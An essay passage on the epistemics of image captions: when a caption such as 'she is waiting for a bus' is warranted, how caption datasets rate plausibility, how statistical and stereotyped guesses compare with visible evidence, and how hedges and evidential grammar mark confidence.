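People speculate in captions even when the instructions tell them not to, and van Miltenburg (2020), in *On the use of human reference data for evaluating automatic image descriptions*, attributes this to the task. It is hard to describe a picture without interpreting it, and interpreting it often means filling in what is missing. Writers usually know how much to fill in because they know what the description is for. An estate agent and a detective describing the same kitchen each know what to leave out. Crowd workers got a picture with no context, and nobody told them what the captions were for or who would read them. Some of those who wrote German captions went to online forums to discuss what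 the purpose might be. Van Miltenburg and colleagues also suggest that workers may fear losing their fee if a caption is too general, and so look for something to add to a dull picture.

Hodosh's team and van Miltenburg start from the same fact, that the writers had no context, and draw opposite conclusions from it. Van Miltenburg is clearly right that the writers speculated, but it is less certain that they did so because they weren't given a purpose. We can't tell from the comparison of languages, because the researchers deliberately kept the task the same in all three. A proper test would give the same pictures to two groups of writers and tell only one group who the readers were. That group might not speculate less, since a writer who knows that the reader is blind may decide that "she is waiting for a bus" is the most useful thing to write.

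### One action, several descriptions

Claims 3 and 4 about the bus stop, that the woman is waiting for a bus and that she is on her way to work, both depend on her purpose. In *Intention*, the standard treatment of purpose, the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) imagines a man working the handle of a pump. He is moving his arm up and down, but he is also pumping water, refilling the supply of a house and poisoning the people who live there, because somebody has contaminated the source.

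Anscombe argues that the man is doing one thing, which has four descriptions. The question "Why?" links them. He is moving his arm because he is pumping water, and he is pumping water to refill the supply. Each answer gives the intention behind the action as previously described. Other descriptions are true of him but fall outside the series. For example, his arm is casting a shadow on a rockery, but if someone asked why he was doing that, he might reply that he didn't know he was.

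The woman at the bus stop could answer a similar set of questions:

- "Why are you standing there?" "I'm waiting for the number 14."
- "Why are you waiting for the number 14?" "I'm going to work."

If she is telling the truth, then "standing", "waiting for a bus" and "going to work" all describe what she is doing at that moment. The photograph is little help with the last two descriptions because they don't add any separate movement or event that the camera missed. A sharper picture would show the same woman in the same position.

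The series has an end. If somebody asks why she is going to work, she may say that she wants to pay off her car, but nobody who saw her standing on a pavement would say that she is paying off her car. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention*, the questions have now gone beyond any description of what is happening, and the answers only express the intention with which she acts.

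She could be standing there in a daze with no idea why, so "standing" doesn't depend on how she would answer, but "waiting for a bus" and "going to work" do. Anscombe illustrates this with a version of her pump example in which the man knows the water is poisonous, but says he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. Given that answer, he isn't poisoning the inhabitants intentionally, although they will still die. A second man might pump in order to kill them, and photographs of the two men at work could be identical.

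People can't make something their intention just by announcing it. On Anscombe's account, nobody can do one thing in order to bring about another while accepting that it won't have that result. If the woman knows that today is Sunday and that the 14 doesn't run on Sundays, she can't be waiting for it, whatever she tells us. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, objects that someone who is deceiving himself may act intentionally and have false beliefs about why. For example, the woman might sincerely say that she is waiting for the bus when she really hopes to run into a man who lives across the road. Her sincere answer is the best evidence we could have of her intention, but it can be wrong.

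Anscombe did not think of intentions as secrets either. McGinn, in *Wittgenstein and Anscombe's Intention*, stresses her remark that we can simply look at a man and say what he is doing. McGinn's examples of what a casual observer can report include "catching the bus" and "buying a ticket". Further intentions, she says, usually take background knowledge or some questioning to identify. For an observer on the street, the line between seeing and inferring would then fall somewhere between waiting for the bus and going to work. Someone who has only a photograph may have to draw it sooner.

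Claim 5, that she is late, doesn't belong to the series. Being late could not be her purpose in standing there, and she may be late without knowing it, if her watch has stopped or someone has moved the meeting. Asking her would settle claims 3 and 4 fairly well, but whoever is expecting her would be a better source for claim 5.

### Levels of description

Art historians and librarians have their own ways of ordering descriptions. The art historian Erwin Panofsky opened *Studies in Iconology* (1939) with a man who greets an acquaintance in the street by removing his hat. In purely formal terms, some shapes and colours have changed position. Panofsky then distinguished three levels of meaning:

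1. At the *pre-iconographic* level, the viewer recognises a man, a hat and an action, and perhaps the man's mood.
2. At the *iconographic* level, the viewer knows the custom and understands that the man is greeting someone.
3. At the *iconological* level, the viewer takes the gesture as a sign of the man's character, class and period.

The same applies to paintings. In an example from Art and Popular Culture's *Erwin Panofsky*, someone who stopped at the pre-iconographic level would describe a painting of the Last Supper as 13 men at a table. Each level requires more knowledge than the one below, and van Miltenburg and colleagues observe that caption datasets mostly stay at the lower two.

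In 1986 the librarian Sara Shatford adapted this scheme for picture collections, where people search by subject. She separated what a picture is *of* from what it is *about*. A cartoon in which basketball players dribble a globe is of basketball and about international relations. What a picture is of can be generic or specific. Our photograph is generically of a woman at a bus stop and specifically of Ruth, if that is her name. Someone might say it is about the tedium of commuting. Hodosh's team adopted the generic-specific distinction and argued that computers should learn generic descriptions, except for famous people and landmarks such as the Eiffel Tower.

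These levels don't rank descriptions by how well the picture supports them, so a guideline that allowed only the bottom level would admit some guesses and exclude some safe descriptions. Panofsky ordered descriptions by how much the viewer has to know, and Shatford by what someone might search for. Panofsky put mood at the bottom, along with hats and tables, but viewers can only guess the mood of the woman at the bus stop because her face is too small to read. "The Eiffel Tower" is specific and needs cultural knowledge, yet it is one of the safest descriptions for a clear photograph of the tower in Paris.

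Sometimes a viewer infers the pre-iconographic description from the iconographic one. For example, damp might have destroyed part of a painting on a church wall, so that only nine of the figures survive, but the bread, the wine and the man in the middle still make it clear that this is the Last Supper. A viewer who says that there were originally 13 men at the table has inferred it from knowing the subject, and is less certain of the number of men than of the subject.

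### The ski slope

An everyday example doesn't need any art history. Someone on a moving chairlift takes a blurred photograph of a ski slope. It shows the cables of the lift, a wide white run and about ten dark figures spread out down it, with curved tracks behind them. The nearest figure is a man in a red jacket with a dark smudge beside each hand. Compare two captions:

- "People are skiing."
- "The man is holding two poles."

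The caption about skiing has better support than the one about poles, though the one about poles looks more cautious. The lift, the run, the tracks and the spacing of the figures all point to skiing, and the caption would still have support if the viewer were mistaken about any one of them. The only evidence for the poles is two smudges. The man may have dropped a pole, or the smudges may be gloves hanging from his wrists. A viewer who sees two poles has probably inferred them from knowing that skiers carry two. Even so, a rater with a rule against interpreting activities might strike out the skiing and keep the poles, because "skiing" names an activity, the first of van Miltenburg's six categories, while the other caption mentions a person, some objects and where they are.

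One could object that the higher description depends on the lower ones, so it can't be reliable if they aren't. Van Miltenburg, drawing on Shatford and others, notes that the levels build on each other, since we have to recognise separate things before we can reason about how they are related. Song and colleagues similarly write the reasoning in their storytelling pictures as A1 + A2 + … → B, where each A is a clue in the picture and B is the conclusion.

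If there are enough figures, we can be nearly sure that people are skiing without being sure that any one of them is a skier. Suppose that each of the ten figures has a 60 per cent chance of being a skier, and that the chances are independent. "People are skiing" is true if at least two of them are, and the probability of that is 1 − 0.4¹⁰ − 10 × 0.6 × 0.4⁹, or about 99.8 per cent. The claim about the poles needs both smudges to be poles. If each has a 70 per cent chance, the probability is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 per cent. The true gap is narrower, because the chances are not really independent. If the run is full of snowboarders, we are wrong about every figure at once, and a man with one pole probably has another. But the claim about skiing still has an advantage, because it can be true even if we are wrong about several figures, while the claim about the poles is false if we are wrong about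 either smudge.

Annotators get objects wrong too. For *A Pipeline for Creative Visual Storytelling* (2018), people listed the objects in a picture and then said what they inferred from it. One inferred a "dingy, sparse office" from a desk and a computer, but remarked that the window looked odd for an office building. Another misinterpreted a suitcase, although identifying objects is supposed to be easier than making inferences from them.

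One photograph captioned in three languages shows the back of a street organ in a Dutch shopping street. All the Dutch writers and two of the Germans identified it. The writers in English did not know what it was. One wrote "strange looking wood trailer", another wrote "unusual looking vehicle", and a third called it a yellow truck. The correct label, "street organ", takes more cultural knowledge than the incorrect "truck".

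Like the visitor who might take the bus sign for an advertisement, the writers in English lacked the background knowledge needed to make the claim. The writers' knowledge of sport also differed. Everybody recognised soccer, but at least one Dutch writer mistook American football for rugby in each of the seven pictures of it, and at least one American called rugby soccer or football in all three pictures of rugby.

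A more ambitious claim can never be safer than a claim it implies. "She is standing at the stop, waiting for a bus" implies "she is standing at the stop". Anything that would make the shorter claim false, such as her sitting down, would also make the longer one false, so the longer claim can't have more support. The same is true whenever a caption grows by adding words to a sentence in this way, which may be why more descriptive captions seem riskier. But "she is waiting for a bus" doesn't imply that she is standing, since people also wait on benches. If a parked van hid her from the shoulders down, and we could see only the sign, the shelter and her face turned toward oncoming traffic, "waiting for a bus" might well be a safer caption than "standing".

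## Plausible, probable and warranted

Researchers who want to compare the support for thousands of claims usually ask people to score each claim, for example from 1 to 5 for how likely it is given the picture. A rater who gives "she is waiting for a bus" a 4 could be reporting the claim's plausibility (how likely people judge it to be), its probability (how often such claims are true in similar situations), or its warrant (the reason the picture gives to believe it).

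We could check plausibility with just a survey. To check probability, we would have to take many photographs like ours and wait to see how many of the women got on a bus. That proportion would depend on what counts as "like ours", since it may be different for everyone at bus stops, for women in office clothes, and for people who stand outside an empty shelter. We can't test warrant directly, but we can ask how much less confident in the caption a person would be if they had never seen the picture.

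### The cost of each step

The claims about the bus stop form a chain in which each claim assumes that those above it are true. The figures below are invented because there is no data on these women.

| Claim | Probability, if the claims above it are true | Probability that it and all the claims above it are true |
|---|---|---|
| There is a bus stop. | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| A woman is standing at it. | 0.98 | 0.97 |
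| She is waiting for a bus. | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| She is on her way to work. | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| She is late. | 0.10 | 0.03 |

Each figure in the last column is the product of the middle-column figures down to that row. The first three claims together have a probability of about 0.82, and adding the last two divides that by 25.

The 0.03 is the probability of the whole story. "She is late" is more probable on its own, because she might be late for something else, such as the dentist. If one person in ten at a bus stop is late for something, that claim has a probability of 0.1, about three times that of the story. A rater who judges claims one at a time can miss how the probability falls as claims are added. Four successive steps of 0.85 might each look acceptable, but the chance that all four are true is only 0.52.

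Suppose a second photograph, taken a moment later, shows the woman glancing at her watch, and that someone who is late is four times as likely to do this as someone who is not. If 10 of 100 women on their way to work are late, and 4 of those 10 glance at their watches, then 9 of the other 90 do too. Of the 13 women who glance at their watches, 4 are late, or about 31 per cent.

Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

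new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the cue is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here the odds before the cue are 0.1/0.9, or 1 to 9. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of 4 gives 4 to 9, a probability of 4/13, or 0.31. The probability of the whole story rises from 0.03 to 0.10, provided that the glance doesn't change the probabilities of the earlier steps.

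A cue with a ratio of 1 leaves the probability unchanged. Late and punctual passengers both look up the road for the bus, so her gaze is no evidence that she is late, though it helps to show that she is waiting. Raising the probability that she is late from 0.1 to 0.9 would take a ratio of 81, and few things visible in a still photograph are 81 times as common among late people as among punctual ones. Several weaker cues could together raise it that far, but only if they are independent. A frown with the same ratio as the glance would bring the probability to 0.64. But if the frown and the glance both come from an impatient temperament, that calculation counts the same evidence twice.

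People can also judge such changes without numbers. In *Defeasible Visual Entailment*, Zhang, Jing and Gogate (2024) assembled about 97,000 examples, each with a photograph, a claim about it and an extra fact that makes the claim more or less likely. One photograph shows a brown dog running through a field, and the claim is that it is chasing a rabbit. The claim becomes more likely if the dog is a hunting dog, and less likely if a ball has just bounced. Three workers rated 812 extra facts written by models, on a five-point scale from "weakens a lot" to "strengthens a lot". Their agreement was high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.80, but it covers only how each fact changes the likelihood of the claim, not how likely the claim is overall. Two people can agree that a glance at a watch makes it more likely that someone is late, even if one of them first put the chance at 5 per cent and the other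 at 40.

### Best guesses, with no "maybe"

The largest source of real ratings of claims about places, actions and motives is *HL Dataset* (Cafagna, van Deemter and Gatt, 2023), whose captions were written by people who were told to guess. *HL Dataset* uses 14,997 photographs, each with at least one person in it, from COCO, a large collection whose own captions name visible objects. Three crowd workers per picture each answered three questions, about the place, what the person was doing, and why. This produced 134,973 captions, nine for each picture. COCO describes one photograph as "a woman and a boy sitting in the snow outside of a cabin". The new captions add that this is a ski resort, that the two are relaxing after a round of skiing, and that they want to have a good time together.

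The instructions tell workers "Don't think too much" and invite them to use common sense and their own interpretation. Workers who are unsure should give their best guess. They must not write "I think", "I suppose" or "Maybe", or offer two possibilities joined by "or". The instructions give "They are on a family holiday" as an example of a reason for skiing. A worker who is almost certain of this therefore writes the same sentence as one who thinks it only slightly more likely than anything else.

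Because the captions don't show how sure their writers were, Cafagna and colleagues asked other people to rate them. These raters saw the picture, the question and the answer, and scored how likely the answer was given the image, from 1 ("Not likely at all") to 5 ("Very likely"). The mean score was 4.47 (standard deviation 0.78) and the median was 5. Raters sometimes rejected an answer. For one hard picture, "in the restaurant" scored 1 and "the picture is taken outside a library" scored 3. Answers to the "why" question scored only slightly below the rest, although the three workers' reasons for each picture differed more, in wording and in meaning, than their answers to the other two questions.

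Motives score surprisingly high, given that nobody can see them and the workers were guessing. One explanation is that many of the reasons are vague. The most common word in them is "want", and "enjoy" and "fun" are also frequent. It is hard to be wrong in saying that people at a ski resort want to have a good time, or that the woman at the bus stop wants to get somewhere, so both statements would deserve a 5.

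The choice of photographs also helps. The most frequent verbs in the action captions are "play", "ski", "surf" and "skateboard", and most people do these things for pleasure. A bus stop says much less about where its passengers are going. (The formula can still go wrong. One worker explained that a man sitting on a toilet was "doing it just for fun".)

The scale is coarse at the top. "Very likely" could describe a claim with a probability of 0.85 or 0.999, so we cannot tell from a median of 5 whether the typical caption is wrong one time in seven or one time in a thousand.

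Before hiring raters, Cafagna and colleagues gave candidates the same items that trained participants had rated in a pilot study. They added each candidate's ratings to the trained group's, recalculated agreement, and kept the candidate only if agreement stayed above half its original level. This is a sensible way to remove people who click at random, but it may also have removed some who read pictures in unusual ways or were reluctant to guess at motives.

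The most important explanation is probably that raters scored each answer separately. Suppose one worker says the woman at the bus stop is going to work, another says she is going shopping, and a third says she is visiting her mother. Each story is natural enough that a rater might give it a 4. But if a 4 meant a probability of 0.75, the three probabilities would add up to 2.25, and they can't exceed 1 if only one story can be true. The rater is scoring plausibility, meaning how easily each story fits the picture. Cafagna and colleagues use the scores in much the same way, to separate widely shared interpretations from idiosyncratic ones, and they point out that two different interpretations of one picture could both score high.

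### Clues and inferences

Hessel, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *The Abduction of Sherlock Holmes*, asked people to show what their guesses were based on. Their dataset, Sherlock, has 363,000 clue-and-inference pairs for 81,000 photographs and 22,000 film stills. Workers drew a box around something in the image, described it and wrote what it suggested. For example, they inferred from wet pavement that it had rained recently, and from name tags that the people wearing them didn't know each other.

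This kind of reasoning, from evidence to the explanation that seems to account for it best, is called abduction. The explanation can be wrong even when the evidence is clear. For example, someone who sees wet pavement may infer that it rained when a street cleaner had left it wet.

The writers rated their own inferences, calling 31 per cent definite, 51 per cent likely and 18 per cent possible. Other workers then checked 17,000 of the pairs, three workers to a pair, and found 97.5 per cent of them reasonable given the image. If those pairs had the same mix of confidence ratings as the full set, at least 86 per cent of the inferences rated only possible were judged reasonable. Whether an inference is reasonable is therefore a much easier test than whether it is likely, and an inference can pass the easier test even if it is probably false.

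Hessel and colleagues also measured how much people agree about which inferences are more plausible. For each of 957 images, they used a model to select ten inferences that people had written about other images. Each had to score higher with the model than the inference written for the image itself. Two raters then scored each candidate from 1 to 3. A 3 meant the statement was probably true and the highlighted part of the image supported it. A 2 meant it was probably true but another part would support it better, and a 1 meant it was irrelevant or verifiably incorrect.

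These options combine two questions, whether the claim is probably true and whether the box is in the right place. None of them fits a claim like "she is on her way to work", which is relevant and probably false, though nothing in the picture refutes it. Raters still had to choose a number for such claims, and two raters who agreed about the woman could easily have chosen different ones.

The measure of agreement takes every pair of candidates that a rater scored differently and counts how often someone else puts them in the same order. Guessing would get half of these right, so the researchers subtract 50 from the percentage and double the result, which makes 0 chance level and 100 perfect agreement. People reached 42.3, which means they put about 71 per cent of the pairs in the same order.

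Hessel and colleagues don't explain exactly how they compared one rater with another, and the treatment of ties could matter a lot. With only three scores available, a rater will often give two candidates the same one. If this happened in 40 of every 100 pairs and a coin toss settled the order, about 20 of the 71 matches would come from the tosses. The other 51 would come from the remaining 60 pairs, which is agreement of 85 per cent. The test was also hard by design, because the model had removed most of the obviously bad candidates. So the 42.3 shows that people often differ in how they rank inferences that all look reasonable, but it doesn't measure how often they would differ over an ordinary caption.

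### True, possibly true or false

Other researchers use three labels instead of a score. The labels come from a study of text, *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015). Crowd workers saw a caption from Flickr30K, the dataset with the boss and the employee, but not the photograph. Each worker wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photograph (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely false (contradiction). For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions suggest "There are animals outdoors" for entailment, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" for neutral and "The pets are sitting on a couch" for contradiction. The finished dataset has about 570,000 pairs of sentences.

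*Visual Entailment* (2019) replaced each original caption with its photograph and kept the label. A rater or model must then decide whether the photograph makes the claim true, makes it false or leaves it open. *VEglue* (2024) gives an example similar to the bus stop one. For a photograph of a girl and a boy, the claim "a girl and a boy are waiting for their father" is neutral, because the photograph can't show whom they are waiting for.

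The replacement produced many wrong labels, because a photograph usually contains more than its caption. A caption about a crowd may leave open whether the people are outdoors, while the photograph shows that they are. Do, Camburu and colleagues (2020), in *e-SNLI-VE*, checked 150 neutral examples and found about 31 per cent wrong. When workers relabelled the neutral claims in the validation and test sets, only about 62 per cent stayed neutral, while 21 per cent became false and 17 per cent true. A similar check of 535 examples for *e-ViL* (2021) changed 39 per cent of the labels. The labels changed because the evidence did, although each claim was as plausible a story as before. The three labels therefore follow warrant in a way that the 1 to 5 scores may not.

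However, the labels don't specify how much support is enough, and researchers word the top one differently. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, ask for claims that are "definitely true given the premise", where the premise is the picture. Do and colleagues ask whether the image gives enough evidence to conclude that the claim is true. In *Natural Language Inference from Multiple Premises* (2017), which presents a text dataset, raters could accept a sentence that "definitely (or very probably)" describes the scene. "She is waiting for a bus", at 0.82, would be neutral for Riedler and colleagues but might count as true under the 2017 instructions. Taken literally, "definitely" would make even "there is a bus stop" neutral, because the stop could be a film-set replica, but few raters take it that literally.

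A wider problem is that the neutral label covers nearly the whole range of probability. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertain Natural Language Inference*, had people relabel about 61,600 of Bowman's sentence pairs with a probability. One caption reads "A man is singing into a microphone", and all five of these claims about it had been labelled neutral:

| Claim | Rated probability |
|---|---|
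| A man performs a song. | 95% |
| A man is performing on stage. | 84% |
| A male performer is singing a special and meaningful song. | 15% |
| A man is performing in a bar. | 14% |
| A man is singing the national anthem at a crowded stadium. | 0.6% |

Neutral claims were rated about 43 per cent on average, compared with 93 for claims labelled true and 2 for those labelled false. The categories overlap, though. People gave only 78 per cent to the claim that a boy hitting a ball with a bat is playing in a baseball game, although it was labelled true. Filtering captions by label would keep this claim but remove the one that a man is performing a song.

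Chen and colleagues also addressed the crowding of scores at the top of the scale. Their raters used a slider with 10,000 positions, stretched near 0 and 1 so that raters could distinguish 99 per cent from 99.9 per cent. Each rater saw five pairs at once and adjusted their scores relative to one another.

The results look like probabilities but are still judgements of plausibility. For "An elderly woman crafts a design on a loom", people gave 92 per cent to "The woman is a seamstress". But a loom is for weaving, not sewing, and the woman may be retired or weaving for pleasure. The raters seem to have matched an elderly woman and some cloth with a familiar occupation. Recording such a match precisely on a slider doesn't make it more accurate.

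Counting labels does not give us a probability either. If six raters in ten mark a claim as true, all ten may think it is about 60 per cent likely, or six may be sure of it on one reading of the sentence while four reject it on another. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) has examples of both.

### Most people at bus stops

A claim's warrant depends on more than its probability, even if we knew exactly how often each claim comes true in photographs like ours. About nine people in ten are right-handed, so "she is right-handed" has a probability of about 0.9, although nothing in the photograph shows which hand the woman writes with. "She is waiting for a bus" has a probability of 0.82. A guideline that accepted only claims above 0.85 would accept the first claim and reject the second, which is the reverse of what most readers would want.

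Evidence can also support a claim that remains improbable. The woman's glance at her watch is a reason to think that she is late, but the probability that she is late is still only 0.31. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap distinguished how probable a claim is given the evidence from how much the evidence has raised its probability. The photograph makes lateness much more probable, though not probable enough to put in a caption. It doesn't change the probability of right-handedness, which was already high.

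We could therefore require that a claim be probable because of the picture. "She is waiting for a bus" seems to pass, since few women are waiting for a bus at any given moment and the photograph raises the probability to 0.82. But much of that increase comes just from seeing that she is at a bus stop. The rest could come from the fact that most people at bus stops are waiting for a bus, and it is unclear whether a fact about other people is a reason to believe this of her.

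Philosophers have discussed this question mainly through legal examples. In *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), L. Jonathan Cohen imagines a rodeo where 1,000 people are in the seats but only 499 have paid. If the organisers sue a spectator chosen at random, the probability that he didn't pay is 0.501. Civil courts decide on the balance of probabilities, so the organisers ought to win. They could then win against everybody else in the same way, including the 499 who paid. Most people think the court should reject the claim, and raising the share of gatecrashers to 90 per cent doesn't obviously change their minds. Yet they would accept the testimony of an eyewitness who says he saw the man climb the fence, even if such witnesses are wrong more than one time in ten.

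One explanation is that evidence must be causally connected to the fact it is supposed to prove. Judith Jarvis Thomson argues for this in "Liability and Individualized Evidence" (1986). The man's climbing the fence caused the witness's report, but his not paying didn't cause the ticket count to be evidence against him in particular.

In "Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge", David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher (2012) ask what would have happened if the claim had been false. If the man had paid, the witness would probably not have reported seeing him on the fence, but the figures for the crowd would have been practically the same. This test is close to Dretske's condition for seeing that something is so, and it divides claim 3 about the bus stop in two. If the woman were not waiting for anything, she probably wouldn't be standing there looking up the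 road, so her stance and gaze are evidence about her in particular. They don't rule out the friend's car, so a viewer has to rely on what people at bus stops usually do to get from "waiting" to "waiting for a bus".

Martin Smith offers another test in "What Else Justification Could Be" (2010). In his example, a computer picks its background colour at random, showing red once in a million times and blue otherwise. Someone in the next room who knows this can be almost certain that the screen is blue. A passer-by who looks at the screen and sees blue might be slightly less certain, since eyes can fail, but Smith thinks that only the passer-by is justified in believing that it is blue. If the screen turned out to be red, the person next door would just have been unlucky, while the passer-by's mistake would need an explanation, such as a trick of the light.

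A rater could ask how much explanation a possibility would need if it turned out to be true. If the woman turned out to be left-handed, no explanation would be needed. If she turned out not to be waiting for anything, we would want to know why she was standing there and what she was looking at. If she was waiting for a friend, a very short explanation would be enough, perhaps that the stop is easy to find.

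However, Smith's test can't replace probability. On his account, if the evidence supports each of several claims, it also supports all of them together. A long caption might make 100 independent claims, each with good support and a probability of 0.99. The chance that the whole caption is right would then be only 37 per cent. Smith's test doesn't supply that number, which someone who needs the caption to be free of mistakes has to know.

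A more basic reply is that all evidence is ultimately statistical, as Frederick Schauer argues in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). A witness is worth believing only because similar witnesses are usually right. Likewise, her gaze up the road is evidence that she is waiting because people who look up the road at bus stops usually are, and the sign is evidence of a stop because such signs usually mark one. If these generalisations are acceptable, it seems arbitrary to reject "most people at bus stops are waiting for a bus".

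Schauer is right that we can't do without generalisations, but only some of them use a feature that would probably have been different if the claim were false, such as a woman's gaze when the claim is that she is waiting for a bus. This difference matters for captions because a blind reader who hears that a woman is standing at a bus stop already knows what people usually do there, and might put the chance that she is waiting for a bus at 80 per cent. If the caption says that she is waiting, the reader will assume that something in the picture showed it and will become nearly certain. If the writer had only the same general knowledge, the reader has counted that knowledge twice.

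The rodeo may be a bad guide to captions. Perhaps we reject the organisers' case because it is unfair to make a man pay for what other people did, and not because the evidence is weak. A caption about a bus doesn't make anyone pay. That seems a fair defence of "waiting for a bus", where a mistake does little harm, but it doesn't cover every guess about a stranger.

### Guessing someone's job

In a hypothetical hospital, 800 nurses and 200 doctors all wear the same plain scrubs. Women make up 720 of the nurses and 100 of the doctors. If a photograph taken there shows a woman in scrubs and nothing else that bears on her job, the probability that she is a nurse is 720/820, or 88 per cent. That is higher than the 82 per cent for waiting for a bus, so a rater who accepts claims on probability alone can't pass "a woman is waiting for a bus" and reject "a nurse stands in a corridor".

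If caption writers relied on the figures and called all 820 women nurses, they would be right 720 times, an accuracy of 88 per cent. The 100 errors would all be about women doctors, so no woman would be captioned as a doctor. Misreading badges, by contrast, would cause errors about both nurses and doctors. The accuracy figure does not show this difference.

Lara Buchak's "Belief, Credence, and Norms" (2014) has an example with the same structure. Your phone disappears from a room where only Jake and Barbara were present, and you know that men are ten times more likely than women to steal phones. The probability that Jake took it is then 10/11, about 91 per cent, but it would be wrong to conclude that he did, or to blame him. Buchak argues that you can be rationally confident of something without being entitled to believe it outright. An unqualified caption such as "a nurse stands in a corridor"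 expresses the belief that the woman is a nurse, rather than the statistic that 88 per cent of women dressed like this are nurses.

The stakes can be even higher with race. Tamar Gendler's "On the Epistemic Costs of Implicit Bias" (2011) discusses an evening in 1995 when the historian John Hope Franklin, who was black, hosted a dinner at his Washington club. He was to receive the Presidential Medal of Freedom the next day. A white woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Franklin replied that the club's attendants were all in uniform and that one of them might help her.

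The woman may have been right that most of the black men in the building were staff, but she could see that Franklin was not wearing a uniform, and that should have outweighed the proportion who were staff. Georgi Gardiner argues in "Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment" (2018) that racist beliefs typically go wrong in this way, by ignoring or misjudging evidence, so we need no special moral rule to condemn them. Rima Basu's *Radical Moral Encroachment* (2019) defends such a rule, arguing that a belief can itself wrong the person it is about and that this raises the amount of evidence the belief needs.

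The two views differ over the hospital case, where the writer has overlooked nothing and the figures are correct. Basu's rule could still exclude "nurse" because of how the mistake affects the women doctors. On Gardiner's approach, the objection has to be that the evidence is too weak to call her a nurse outright. A caption writer can avoid the dispute by writing "a woman in scrubs", which loses nothing that the picture shows.

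A rule that asked for a visible clue would remove stereotyped guesses based on bare statistics of this sort, but an early trial for Sherlock suggests that some stereotyped guesses are based on a visible clue. Hessel and colleagues gave 70 workers a picture of a bedroom with action figures on the bed, and many of them inferred that it was probably a boy's room. The action figures were a clue, and they might well have been absent if the room were not a boy's. If the room was equally likely to be a boy's or a girl's to begin with, and boys are four times as likely as girls to keep such toys on the bed, the probability that it is a boy's room is 80 per cent. If boys are only one and a half times as likely, the probability is 60 per cent. The workers could not get the right ratio from the picture, so they had to rely on their own ideas about boys and girls, and a rater who shares those ideas will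 find nothing to correct.

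## What a hedge changes

Caption writers who are unsure of a claim can still include it by writing that the woman "appears to be" waiting for a bus, or that she is "probably" on her way to work. Linguists call such wording a hedge. The linguist Bruce Fraser described hedges as a way for speakers to adjust how far they commit to a statement, according to *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026). Cafagna and colleagues banned hedges from the HL Dataset, but models use them, so raters have to decide what makes a hedged claim correct.

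### Three ways to read "appears"

"She appears to be waiting for a bus" could be a weaker claim about the woman, a claim about how things look, or a report of the writer's confidence.

| What the caption is about | Paraphrase | What would make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The woman | She is probably waiting for a bus. | The evidence doesn't make this probable. |
| How things look | She looks like someone waiting for a bus. | She has her back to the road and is walking away. |
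| The writer | I think she is waiting for a bus, but I'm not sure. | The writer doesn't think so, or has no doubt. |

If she is really waiting for a friend's car, the plain caption "she is waiting for a bus" is false. The hedged caption is still true, whether it means that the picture made a bus likely, that she looked like a passenger, or that the writer believed she was waiting for a bus but wasn't sure.

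Now suppose the writer knows the woman is a model posing at a disused stop. She still looks like someone waiting for a bus, since the photographer hired her to look like that. But it isn't probable that she is waiting for one, and the writer doesn't think she is. In *Perceiving* (1957), the philosopher Roderick Chisholm similarly distinguished between using "appears" to express what one is inclined to believe and using it to compare how things look. People can say that railway tracks appear to meet in the distance without believing that they do.

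Other hedges are less ambiguous. "Probably" is usually about likelihood, "looks like" about appearance, and "I think" about the speaker. "Might" commits the writer to very little. "She might be late for work" is wrong only if something rules it out, and the photograph can't do that, just as it can't rule out that her name is Ruth. A hedged claim can therefore be true and still mislead readers who assume something in the picture suggested it.

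A rater who has only the picture can check how the woman looks and estimate how likely she is to be waiting, but can't check the writer's confidence. If the writer is a model, it isn't obvious what its confidence would be.

### Languages that mark the evidence

In some languages, the grammar makes speakers show how they know what they are saying. Alexandra Aikhenvald's *Evidentiality* (2004) describes Tariana, a language of north-west Amazonia. A Tariana speaker who reports that José has played football has to choose one of five endings, depending on the source of the information:

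- *Seen:* the speaker watched him play.
- *Heard:* the speaker heard the game but didn't see it.
- *Inferred:* there are visible signs, such as José's missing football boots.
- *Assumed:* the speaker knows that José usually plays on a Sunday afternoon.
- *Reported:* somebody told the speaker.

If English had these endings, a caption writer would have to mark "she is waiting for a bus" as either "inferred" or "assumed". The writer would use "inferred" if relying on the woman's gaze up the road, and "assumed" if relying on what people at bus stops usually do. An English caption doesn't show which of these the writer relied on. The endings don't have to express doubt, since someone can infer a thing and be sure of it.

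Many linguists have held that "she must be waiting" is weaker than "she is waiting", because people seem to say "must" when they aren't quite certain. Kai von Fintel and Anthony Gillies argue in "Must … Stay … Strong!" (2010) that "must" signals indirect evidence instead. Someone looking out at the rain wouldn't say "it must be raining", but someone who sees people come in with wet umbrellas might. To show that "must" isn't weak, they give the example of a ball that is known to be in one of three boxes. Someone who knows it isn't in the first two can say "it must be in the third" without any doubt, and "must" sounds natural because they haven't looked in the third box.

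Daniel Lassiter replied in "Must, Knowledge, and (In)directness" (2016) with real examples of people saying "must" while admitting that they weren't certain. He also ran a lottery experiment in which most participants accepted a statement that something *must* not have happened, although they knew it was possible. They were much less willing to accept the same statement with "know" or "certain". Lassiter agrees that "must" signals indirect evidence and disputes only how strong the word is.

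If von Fintel and Gillies are right, "she must be waiting for a bus" is false when she is waiting for a friend's car, just as "she is waiting for a bus" would be. On Lassiter's view, the caption with "must" may still be true, because the evidence only has to make it likely enough that she is waiting for a bus.

Both sides accept that "must" signals indirect evidence, so we can use the word as a rough test of whether something is seen or inferred. It would be odd to say "there must be a bus stop" or "she must be standing" about our photograph, but natural to say "she must be waiting for a bus". If a van hid the pole and the shelter and we saw only a queue, "there must be a bus stop" would sound natural too. The answer can still vary from person to person, since a bus driver who recognises passengers at a glance might find "must" odd where a new driver would not.

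### Does a hedge excuse the claim?

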